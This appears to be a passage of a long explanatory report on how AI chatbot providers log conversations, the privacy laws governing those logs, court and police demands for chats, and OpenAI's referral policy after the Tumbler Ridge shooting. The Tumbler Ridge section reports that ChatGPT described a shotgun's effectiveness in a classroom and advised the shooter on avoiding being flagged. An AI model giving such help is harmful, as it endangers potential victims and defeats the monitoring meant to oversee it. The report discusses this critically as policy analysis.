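The numbers that are published can be misleading. OpenAI reports that a moderation model it offers to developers scored 0.95 out of 1 for sexual content and 0.64 for threatening harassment in tests. These scores combine the share of harmful texts found with the share of flags that are correct, but the share of correct flags falls sharply when harmful texts are rarer than they were in the test. OpenAI also publishes how many reports it sends to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. One user or image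 can appear in several reports, so the total doesn't show how many people OpenAI reported. It also doesn't show how many people OpenAI investigated and cleared.

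## What do privacy and confidentiality laws allow?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a provider to have a legal reason for keeping any log about identifiable people, even one it keeps only to catch criminals. The law treats a prompt stored under someone's account as personal data. It also protects the people a prompt mentions. A user who asks for advice about a sister's drinking adds information about the sister's health to the provider's log, probably without telling her. American companies have to follow the GDPR when they offer their services to people in the EU.

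### The rules for a log

The GDPR gives six legal grounds for using personal data. Consent, the best known, works badly for monitoring because a fraudster would refuse it. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) cites legal obligation where a law requires the monitoring, and otherwise mainly "legitimate interests", which applies when a company's reasons for using the data outweigh the effect on the people concerned. It also cites the protection of someone's vital interests for emergencies, such as when OpenAI alerts the parents of a teenager in danger.

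A log with a valid legal ground must still meet other requirements. The rules in this table are settled law, although lawyers often disagree about how to apply them to a particular log.

| Rule | What it means for a log of prompts |
|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | A provider that stores prompts to detect misuse can't freely reuse them for something unrelated, such as advertising |
| Data minimisation | It may store only what detection needs |
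| Storage limitation | It must delete or anonymise the log when the purpose no longer requires it; the GDPR sets no number of days |
| Access | Users can ask for a copy of their data, in principle including scores attached to their account |
| Erasure | Users can ask for deletion, but the provider can refuse in some cases, for example if a law requires it to keep the data |
| Objection | Users can object to monitoring based on legitimate interests, and the provider must stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue |

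The GDPR also restricts decisions made by software alone that affect someone legally or in a similarly serious way. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court applied this rule to Uber, which had shut drivers out of their accounts. Blocking one chatbot answer is unlikely to be serious enough, but closing an account that someone uses to earn a living might be. The provider would then need one of the law's exceptions and would usually have to offer a human review. Approving every ban without looking at the case would not count as human review.

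### Who is responsible for a business customer's data

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a hospital uses a chatbot to summarise patients' letters, the hospital is the controller and the provider is normally its processor. OpenAI acts as a processor under its business contracts. Its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) commits it to using customers' personal data only to deliver the service and only on their instructions. If a patient asks OpenAI for a copy of a letter, OpenAI refers the request to the hospital.

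Monitoring for the provider's own safety purposes fits this arrangement poorly. It is settled law that a processor that decides the purpose and means of some use of the data becomes a controller for that use, but lawyers can argue about whether abuse monitoring makes a provider a controller. Under OpenAI's addendum, the whole contract counts as the customer's instructions, so a hospital that signs a contract providing for monitoring has formally instructed OpenAI to monitor, even though it presumably didn't want anyone to search patients' letters for signs of weapons research.

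The argument that the provider is a controller is stronger for Anthropic's Covered Models. Anthropic chose the purpose of the log and the 30-day minimum, and applied both to customers who had previously arranged for no storage. A contract that calls Anthropic a processor would not settle its role, because that depends on who actually makes the decisions.

If the provider is a controller, it needs its own legal ground for the log. It must make sure patients know about the log and answer their requests itself. The hospital needs a legal ground for giving health data to another controller, which is harder to find than one for hiring a processor. The parties would also need to review some promises in the contract. For example, OpenAI's addendum lets it keep a former customer's personal data only if a law requires it, but its general rules allow it to keep abuse logs for longer to prevent harm.

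### Testing a 30-day log

Suppose a provider keeps every prompt and answer for 30 days, under the user's account, to detect serious misuse, and relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains how to assess this in its *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (final version, 10 November 2026). The provider must pass tests of purpose, necessity and balance, and should document its reasoning before it starts logging. These tests are settled law, but how they apply to this log is a matter of opinion. The guidelines carry weight with regulators but do not bind courts.

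To pass the purpose test, the provider's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real at the time. Foley & Lardner's *No More Default Setting* (2026), a law firm's reading of the guidelines, gives the example of a newspaper that keeps former subscribers' details in case it ever launches a magazine, which fails because the newspaper has no concrete plan. A provider that looks for fraud rings and malware writers should pass, since such people already use its models. "Making AI safe" would probably be too vague as a stated purpose.

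Foley & Lardner stresses that the logged data must be strictly necessary, not merely useful. A log fails this test if the provider could reasonably achieve the same result just as effectively in a less intrusive way, so the provider has to compare the log with the alternatives.

A provider could check each exchange and store nothing, but it would then miss some misuse spread over several requests, as the Oxford benchmark showed. That is a good reason to keep a conversation until it ends, but it doesn't show that the provider still needs the conversation four weeks later.

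A retention period shorter than 30 days might be enough. A provider could check by reviewing its confirmed cases of serious misuse from the past year and recording the age of the oldest prompt investigators needed in each. Thirty days would look reasonable if investigators regularly needed prompts from the fourth week, but would be hard to justify if nearly all the cases depended on the last ten days. The review would miss cases whose evidence the provider had already deleted. Anthropic's published reasons for its 30-day rule don't include such a review.

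The provider could also replace account names with pseudonyms and store the key separately. Its software could still link one person's requests, and a reviewer would look up the name only after a serious flag. This would reduce detection very little, so a provider that didn't do it would have trouble defending its log. The log would still be personal data and need a legal ground, because the provider holds the key and the text of a prompt can identify its writer.

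Business customers could also store the logs themselves. Anthropic planned to phase in its version of this arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, from autumn 2026. If it catches as much misuse as Anthropic's own storage does, Anthropic will find it hard to argue that it needs to hold those customers' logs. The case for customer storage would be weaker when the customer might be the attacker and could tamper with the evidence, and most consumers have no suitable cloud storage.

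**Balance.** The provider then weighs its interest against the effect on users, considering what they reasonably expect and which safeguards protect them. According to Foley & Lardner, a trivial interest can justify only an insignificant effect. The same log could therefore pass this test for a model that can write working cyberattacks and fail it for a small model whose worst likely misuse is spam. Useful safeguards include automatic deletion, a ban on using the log for training, and a rule that nobody reads a conversation unless it has been flagged.

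With these safeguards and pseudonyms, a 30-day log for the most capable models would probably pass the balancing test. The provider's case is weaker on necessity, because it has to show why a shorter period would not be enough.

### Sensitive conversations

A log that passes all three tests must also comply with the GDPR's rule on sensitive data. The GDPR prohibits the use of data that reveal someone's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests are not one of the exceptions. A log of every prompt will contain many sensitive items. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole set under the prohibition.

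The available exceptions don't fit logging well. Explicit consent must be a free choice, which is doubtful if people have to agree to the log to use the chatbot. An exception for substantial public interest requires a specific EU or national law. Providers can argue that they only come across sensitive details by accident, but this is the weakest part of the legal case for logging everything. OpenAI's business addendum similarly states that customers are not meant to transfer sensitive data except where a user unexpectedly includes it.

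The EU may change some of these rules. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on a set of GDPR amendments. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the amendments include an exception for sensitive data in developing and operating AI systems, with added safeguards. Agence Europe reported that an earlier Council draft would not have let developers use the exception for data collected through prompts. Negotiations on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position.

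The most disputed amendment concerns legitimate interests. The privacy campaign group noyb, which opposes the Council's text, argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. The text refers to users' right to object, but noyb considers this no real safeguard because that right applies anyway. If noyb reads the text correctly, a provider might no longer need to pass the three tests to keep a safety log. The text is not final and has not been tested in court.

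Another amendment could matter to developers who replace users' names with codes before sending requests to a provider. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that the same data could be personal for an organisation that can identify the people in it but not for an independent recipient that has no realistic means of doing so. A provider acting as the developer's processor is not independent, so it would not benefit. Prompts that contain names would still be personal data.

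### What regulators have decided about chatbots

The best-known enforcement case began on 20 March 2023, when a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing data about people in Italy. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks.

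In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante concluded that OpenAI had started training its models without identifying a legal ground and had not properly explained its use of personal data. It also criticised the company for lacking age checks, not reporting the March fault to the Garante and not running an earlier information campaign. Chiara (2025) also lists the GDPR's accuracy rule among the rules OpenAI breached.

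A civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the decision on 18 March because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. When a company has its main or only EU establishment in one member state, that state's regulator leads cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then, but the judge held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland. The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. PPC Land notes that this question now falls, in principle, to the Irish authority.

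Some legal scholars think the judge was wrong. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the ruling, argues that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before the subsidiary existed, so nobody could punish it. The critique gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. It argues that DeepSeek could, under the court's reasoning, end all of these cases by opening a subsidiary shortly before the first fine. The scholars suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

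Regulators have also changed companies' behaviour without fines. In June 2024 Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed nearly a year later with better notices and easier ways to object. In August 2024 the same regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using public posts to train its Grok chatbot, and X agreed to stop permanently. PPC Land reports that Canadian regulators concluded in May 2026 that ChatGPT had from the start collected personal data without valid consent.

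These cases mostly concern training, and none of them decided how long a provider may keep chats to look for misuse. Much of the regulators' guidance also concerns training. For example, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from July, covers data that developers collect from websites. A provider designing a safety log therefore has to work mostly from general rules.

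### Laws that require records

Other laws require companies to keep records. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, to record events automatically so that someone can later trace what went wrong. Suppliers of these systems and organisations that use them must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

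These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists automatic logging among the postponed duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

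Most conversations with ChatGPT or Claude will fall outside these rules even then, because a general chatbot is not automatically high-risk. If a company builds a recruitment tool on one of these models, the tool is high-risk and needs logs. Whether the logs must contain full prompts depends on whether tracing a fault requires them.

The amending regulation also bans AI systems that generate material depicting child sexual abuse, or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says these bans apply from 2 December 2026. Image generator providers will probably need to check requests to comply, but they can do so without storing harmless ones.

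The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and must document and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, describes how to comply. Signatories agree to monitor their models after release, for example through user feedback, bug bounties or logging methods that protect privacy. After a serious incident, they must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and keep the related documents for at least five years.

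When one of these duties applies, the provider can rely on legal obligation as its basis for processing data under the GDPR. This basis is more secure than legitimate interests, because the provider doesn't have to pass the three tests and users can't object in the same way. But it covers only what the law requires. Neither the AI Act nor the code requires a provider to keep every prompt for 30 days, so a provider can't use them to justify such a log.

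The duties conflict when a provider learns of an incident late. Suppose it discovers in March that someone used a jailbreak in January to plan a poisoning. It would want January's prompts to report the cause, but under a 30-day limit it has kept only the flagged ones. Keeping everything for a year would help, but would be much harder to justify under the GDPR. In June 2026 IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the European Commission and the EDPB were preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together.

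### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. A chatbot provider can therefore keep logs without first proving that it needs them, unless a state law or a rule for a particular industry applies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, for example by promising to delete chats and then keeping them.

Roughly twenty US states have general privacy laws. California's requires large companies to tell people how long they keep each kind of data, or how they decide, and to keep it no longer than reasonably necessary. People can ask for deletion, but a company may keep data it reasonably needs for security. California's regulations also allow suppliers to use a company's data to protect against fraud and other illegal activity. OpenAI's business addendum promises not to combine one customer's data with data from other sources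 unless the customer directs it to or California law permits it. Without the exception for what the law permits, OpenAI could not compare customers' accounts to find a fraud ring.

Health data has stricter rules, but whether they apply depends on who holds the data. A federal law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, doctors, insurers and companies that handle patient data for them. A hospital must sign a contract called a business associate agreement before it sends patients' information to an AI provider. The provider may then keep logs if the contract allows it, but must protect them and report breaches. Under federal guidance from 2016, a cloud company that stores encrypted patient data needs the agreement even if it cannot read the data because only the customer holds the key.

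HIPAA generally does not protect what someone tells a consumer chatbot about an illness. California has begun to close this gap. Hunton's *Privacy & Cybersecurity Law Blog Update* (2026) lists a new state law that extends medical confidentiality rules to health care chatbots.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires financial firms to protect customers' information and supervise the suppliers who handle it, so a bank has to ask how an AI provider stores the bank's prompts. Securities brokers must also keep their business communications for at least three years, so a broker that asks its AI provider to store nothing may have to keep the exchanges itself. It is less clear when an employee's private question to a chatbot counts as a business communication.

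The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when certain online services may disclose the contents of users' communications. It does little to stop a provider from reading its own logs, because it exempts access the provider authorises. It matters more when someone outside the company, such as the police, wants the conversations.

It is unclear how far the act covers chatbots. One part protects messages held by services that let people communicate, such as email. A chatbot user is not writing to another person, so a court might treat the provider as the message's recipient rather than its carrier. Another part covers companies that store or process data for the public, which describes chatbot providers better, but it protects the contents of that data only if the provider is not authorised to access them for any other purpose.

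If a provider's terms let it use chats to train models, a lawyer could therefore argue that the act no longer protects those chats. Safety monitoring is less clear, because a provider can argue that checking for misuse is part of processing the request. Congress wrote the act decades before this argument arose, and the wording supports more than one answer.

### China

Chinese law generally requires online services to know who their users are. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs record how a network operates and any security events, so they need not contain every prompt. The law also requires people to give their real identity for services such as phone contracts, messaging and publishing online. Rules on AI-generated content that took effect in 2023 require providers to verify users' identities, for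 instance through an identity card number or a phone number, which in China is registered to a real person.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI add duties to monitor and report. If a provider discovers that someone is using its service for illegal activity, it must act, for example by warning or suspending the user, then keep the records and report to the authorities. A more specific official standard from 2024 called for providers to check prompts with keywords or classifiers and to take measures such as suspending service after three prohibited prompts in a row or five in one day.

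The same laws also protect users' privacy from the companies. The 2023 measures forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping prompts that can identify a user. According to Tao and colleagues, the 2024 standard requires providers to disclose what personal information they collect "in easily viewed locations". China's general privacy law, unlike the GDPR, has no legitimate-interests ground, so a provider that wants to log more than the law requires usually needs the user's consent.

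The greater danger to users comes from what the state counts as misuse. Besides content such as violence and pornography, the 2023 measures prohibit content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or harms national unity. A classifier that flags questions about explosives can also flag questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and real-name registration links either flag to a person. Logs that identify users would help investigators catch fraudsters in any country, but in China they can also expose people who have only criticised the government.

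## When do conversations reach courts and the police?

A party to a lawsuit can demand stored conversations as evidence, and the police can demand them for an investigation. A provider can also report a user without waiting for a request. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI gave governments content from 84 accounts in response to warrants and similar orders. In the same period, a judge ordered the company to give 20 million conversations to a group of news publishers.

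### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT, and other publishers have brought similar claims. OpenAI argues that training is fair use, which US law permits without the owner's consent. The publishers do not accuse any ChatGPT users of wrongdoing, but they want users' conversations because these could show how often ChatGPT repeats articles or saves people from having to read them.

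In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise delete. The publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete the evidence. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for universities, and customers with zero data retention. A few users asked to join the case to object, but the court refused because they weren't parties to it.

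OpenAI called the order far too broad and said it broke the company's promise to delete chats within 30 days. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that he pointed to OpenAI's user agreement, which allowed the company to keep data for legal proceedings. The promise had always had this exception, but few users are likely to have expected a newspaper's copyright claim to trigger it for nearly everyone.

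OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, by agreement between the two sides. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI keeps the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving chats from accounts linked to websites the publishers listed, wherever the users are.

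Meanwhile the publishers had demanded to read older conversations, first 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, and later 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the smaller set as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business and API customers. On 7 November 2025 Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to hand over the sample within a week of removing identifying details. She relied partly on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in a copyright case of its own.

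OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the results. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported that Stein upheld Wang's refusal to allow this on 5 January 2026. The law firm Jones Walker explains that chats unrelated to the publishers' articles could still show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with journalism. Stein called users' privacy interests sincere but thought three safeguards protected them well enough: the small size of the sample, the removal of personal details, and an existing court order restricting how the parties may use evidence. He also distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls, because users had "voluntarily submitted" their words to OpenAI.

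That distinction is accurate, but it would apply to almost anything people type into an online service. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the people who wrote the chats, and that anonymisation might not keep them private. The immediate danger to any one user seems small, because the publishers' lawyers have no reason to identify anyone and OpenAI says its access controls stop them from copying or printing irrelevant chats. A more lasting effect is that other litigants now know they can ask for a provider's logs in bulk.

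Two months later, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. OpenAI had to work out with the publishers how to remove personal details from these chats too. In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting chat logs and concealing tools that could search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Deleting chats can evidently lead to complaints from a provider's opponents in court, even though users may also complain if the provider keeps them.

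In a brief filed on 23 October 2026, OpenAI said its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) adds that, according to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts found similarly tiny rates. If so, almost everyone in the sample had a private conversation disclosed even though it contained no copied article. The publishers could answer that a paraphrase can also replace an article, and the 24 exact matches don't measure how often that happens. According to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026), both sides were waiting at the start of November for Stein to rule on fair use without a full trial.

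### Asking a chatbot about a lawsuit

People involved in a court case may have to disclose their own chats. US law generally keeps conversations with a lawyer out of evidence, but in *United States v. Heppner* in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York refused to extend this protection to documents that a man accused of fraud had created with Claude. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to the authorities, and that the man's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. Federal agents had seized the documents in a search of the man's home, so even the shortest retention period at Anthropic would not have helped him.

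In the same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff without a lawyer hand over ChatGPT material. The judge relied on a separate rule that protects preparation for a lawsuit. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because people who represent themselves do the preparation that a lawyer would otherwise do. Neither decision binds other courts, and someone who asks a chatbot about a legal problem can't assume the answer will stay private.

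### Demands from governments

Before giving police a user's name, email address or payment record, OpenAI requires at least a subpoena, a written demand that US prosecutors and agencies can often issue without asking a judge. For prompts and answers, it requires a search warrant or an equivalent order. To get a warrant, investigators must persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime.

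When someone's life may be in danger, officers can send an emergency request instead. They must explain why they have no time for the usual procedure and how the data would prevent the harm. OpenAI then decides whether to help. It tells the user before it discloses anything to a government, unless the law forbids this or circumstances are exceptional, such as an emergency in which a warning could endanger someone.

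Investigators can also stop data from being deleted while they apply for a warrant. At their request, OpenAI's US company preserves a user's data for up to 90 days, and for another 90 if they renew the request. They have to make the first request before the ordinary retention period ends. For users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI's Irish company holds the data, and police from other countries normally have to go through the Irish authorities.

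OpenAI published the 2025 figures below in its report for that half-year, and the 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-content (account details, payments) | 224 | 620 |
| Content (prompts, answers, files) | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

Content requests nearly doubled from one half-year to the next, and the other two kinds nearly tripled. ChatGPT's audience grew much more slowly, so investigators have presumably become more likely to think of asking for chats. The totals are still very small for a service with more than a billion users.

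In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65% of the non-content requests and 83% of the content requests, but only one of the ten emergency requests. It may have judged most of the emergencies unconvincing or had no relevant data, but the counts don't show which. The 2025 report also doesn't break the requests down by country or suspected crime.

The table omits national security demands because US law allows companies to report them only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249 demands, affecting 0 to 249 accounts, so the true number of demands could be zero or more than three times the number of content requests. The table also omits demands from private litigants such as the New York Times, chats that police find on a suspect's phone, and everything OpenAI reports on its own initiative.

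### Reports that the law requires

US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know about it. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. The total is roughly 160 times the number of government requests in the table for the same period.

OpenAI says the reports can include the material itself and information about the user and the child. The centre reviews the reports and sends them to the police, who can therefore receive a user's details without first getting a warrant. This is easier to accept for abuse images than it would be for most conversations, because the image itself is usually illegal and a reviewer doesn't have to guess what the user will do next.

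### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

To decide whether to report a threat of violence, a company has to guess what the user will do. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the Canadian province of British Columbia, for descriptions of gun violence. Several of the employees who reviewed the account wanted to alert the authorities. OpenAI's leaders decided against it and closed the account. Dupré reports in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that OpenAI later admitted Van Rootselaar had opened another account.

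On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge: her mother, her stepbrother, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. She then shot herself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the company's failure to alert the police, and OpenAI says it would refer the same account to them today.

The decision was part of a wider disagreement at OpenAI about when to contact the police. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* relays a Wall Street Journal investigation based on people familiar with the matter. It describes a meeting the previous summer at which OpenAI staff went through about ten cases to settle when the company should contact the police. OpenAI was referring some 15 to 30 cases a year, and its investigators wanted to refer far more. Its lawyers argued for more privacy, and the company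 was concerned that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person and their family.

In one of the cases, OpenAI had reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. Staff also debated a teenager in Texas who spent hours acting out a school shooting with ChatGPT and uploaded a map of the school and photos of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not report him, and he has committed no violence that employees know of. In Mint's account, the Texas teenager's conversations look at least as alarming as Van Rootselaar's, so reviewers probably could not have told beforehand which of the two would kill. But they would not have needed to be certain to justify asking the police to check on both.

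The shooter's chats are now the subject of several disputes. Families of the victims have filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia filed its own in California in September 2026, and that its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province. The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its interactions with the shooter, and OpenAI has asked a court to review that order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

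Some of the conversations became public through the press instead. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) reports that the magazine Mother Jones found ChatGPT had described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised the shooter on how to avoid being flagged. If that is right, the failure began before anyone considered calling the police. Refusing these requests more reliably, or enforcing a ban that kept her from returning, would not have required OpenAI to disclose anything.

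### OpenAI's new policy and its results

On 28 April 2026 OpenAI set out when it contacts the police. Its investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health experts in difficult cases. The company alerts the police if a user's chats suggest an "imminent and credible" danger to other people. The user does not need to have named a target, a weapon and a time. Dupré points out that OpenAI did not mention Tumbler Ridge in the announcement, which it published the day before the families' seven lawsuits became public.

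The policy concerns harm to other people. OpenAI had earlier said that it did not refer users at risk of self-harm to the police, out of respect for their privacy, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. It has preferred to contact someone close to a user in distress. It may notify a teenager's parents if their accounts are linked, and in April it promised a feature that would let adults choose a trusted person for it to contact.

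Referrals have risen steeply. On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that pace, it would make over 800 a year, at least 25 times as many as before. The earlier figure comes from unnamed insiders, who may have counted differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

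OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports. The first is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He must have been arrested in June, so the referral was not one of the 200 from the third quarter.

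The farmer denies the accusations. His lawyer says OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, this is a serious objection, because the replies could show whether ChatGPT suggested a violent story or the farmer raised it himself. OpenAI could prevent this objection in future cases by sending the whole exchange.

OpenAI's other link is to a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The Ukrainian-language article *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, from bzh.life, appears to describe the same case. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in detail how he meant to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's systems flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company told the FBI. A court later sentenced him to eight years' probation and barred him from contacting her or owning a gun. This case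 is better evidence for referrals than the Brazilian one because it involved an identifiable person to protect and a court has imposed a sentence.

Two examples are still weak evidence about the other referrals. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not disclose the countries involved, the number of arrests or the results for earlier quarters. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with one covering the second half of 2026, but it has not committed to any particular figures. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real danger. To calculate it, OpenAI would need the police to tell it what happened, which they may not always do.

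### Should OpenAI report more people?

The argument for a lower threshold is that a referral takes OpenAI little effort, while an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge is irreversible. The police can also look for evidence that OpenAI doesn't have, such as a gun licence, earlier complaints or previous calls to the same house. That evidence may change how they interpret a conversation that seems ambiguous on its own.

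But serious violence is so rare that lowering the threshold for reporting will lead even careful reviewers to report many harmless people. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford quoted in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, says current technology can't reliably tell a novelist plotting a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. He thinks a credible threat shows up only in behaviour over several sessions, so the provider would have to store more data to detect it. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, warns that biased training data could lead monitoring systems to flag members of minority groups more often. Some people may also stop telling chatbots about violent thoughts, including people a chatbot might have persuaded to seek help.

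The harm from a mistaken report depends largely on what the police do with it. A phone call to a teenager's parents is unpleasant, but an armed visit can be dangerous, and a suspect in another country may spend weeks in jail. OpenAI can't control the police response once it sends a report, which is a good reason to keep the threshold high for vague fantasies and lower it when a user threatens a particular person or describes concrete preparations. Under this rule, OpenAI would have reported the man in Florida and probably the Texas teenager.

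US privacy law may also limit what OpenAI can report to the authorities. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider voluntarily disclose the contents of a communication to them if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI's requirement that harm be imminent roughly matches this exception. It is unsettled whether the act covers chatbots, but if it does, a policy of reporting remote or speculative threats could break the law.

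### Proposals for a duty to report

Some politicians want to take the choice away from the companies. Sharma, whose party lost power in British Columbia in autumn 2026, asked the incoming government to continue the province's lawsuit and keep pressing Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code in response to AI. In the United States, therapists in many states have a duty to warn people whom a patient credibly threatens. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told TechCentral.ie that courts have not clearly extended this duty to AI providers, because a chatbot lacks the special relationship that a therapist has with a patient. Therapists also have training and can lose their licence.

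A law could require a provider to report threats it knows about, as US law does for child abuse material. Such a law would have applied to Van Rootselaar's first account, which OpenAI's staff had read. It would also give companies a reason to look less carefully, since they would not have to report threats they had not found. Or they might report every doubtful case to protect themselves.

A law could instead require providers to search all conversations for threats. The civil rights lawyer Jenin Younes argues that compulsory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government and usually requires the police to get a warrant. It does not restrict a company that searches its own systems for its own reasons. But if the state compels the search, a court may treat the company as the state's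 agent. A judge could then exclude the evidence, so the law might make some dangerous people harder to convict.

Compulsory searches can be constitutional. In 1989, in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association*, the Supreme Court treated drug tests of railway workers under federal rules as government searches, but upheld them without warrants because of the danger to the public. A government could make the same argument for searching every chatbot conversation, but it would be harder to win, because the drug tests applied to workers in a heavily regulated industry, while the chatbot searches would also cover people making ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe.

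Congress avoided this problem for child abuse material by requiring providers to report what they find without requiring them to search for it. Even so, in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known abuse images, because no Google employee had looked at them first. Having an employee read a conversation before OpenAI refers it can therefore help keep the evidence admissible if the threat is real, and it can also protect an innocent user from a mistaken report.

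## What do users expect, and does monitoring change what they do?

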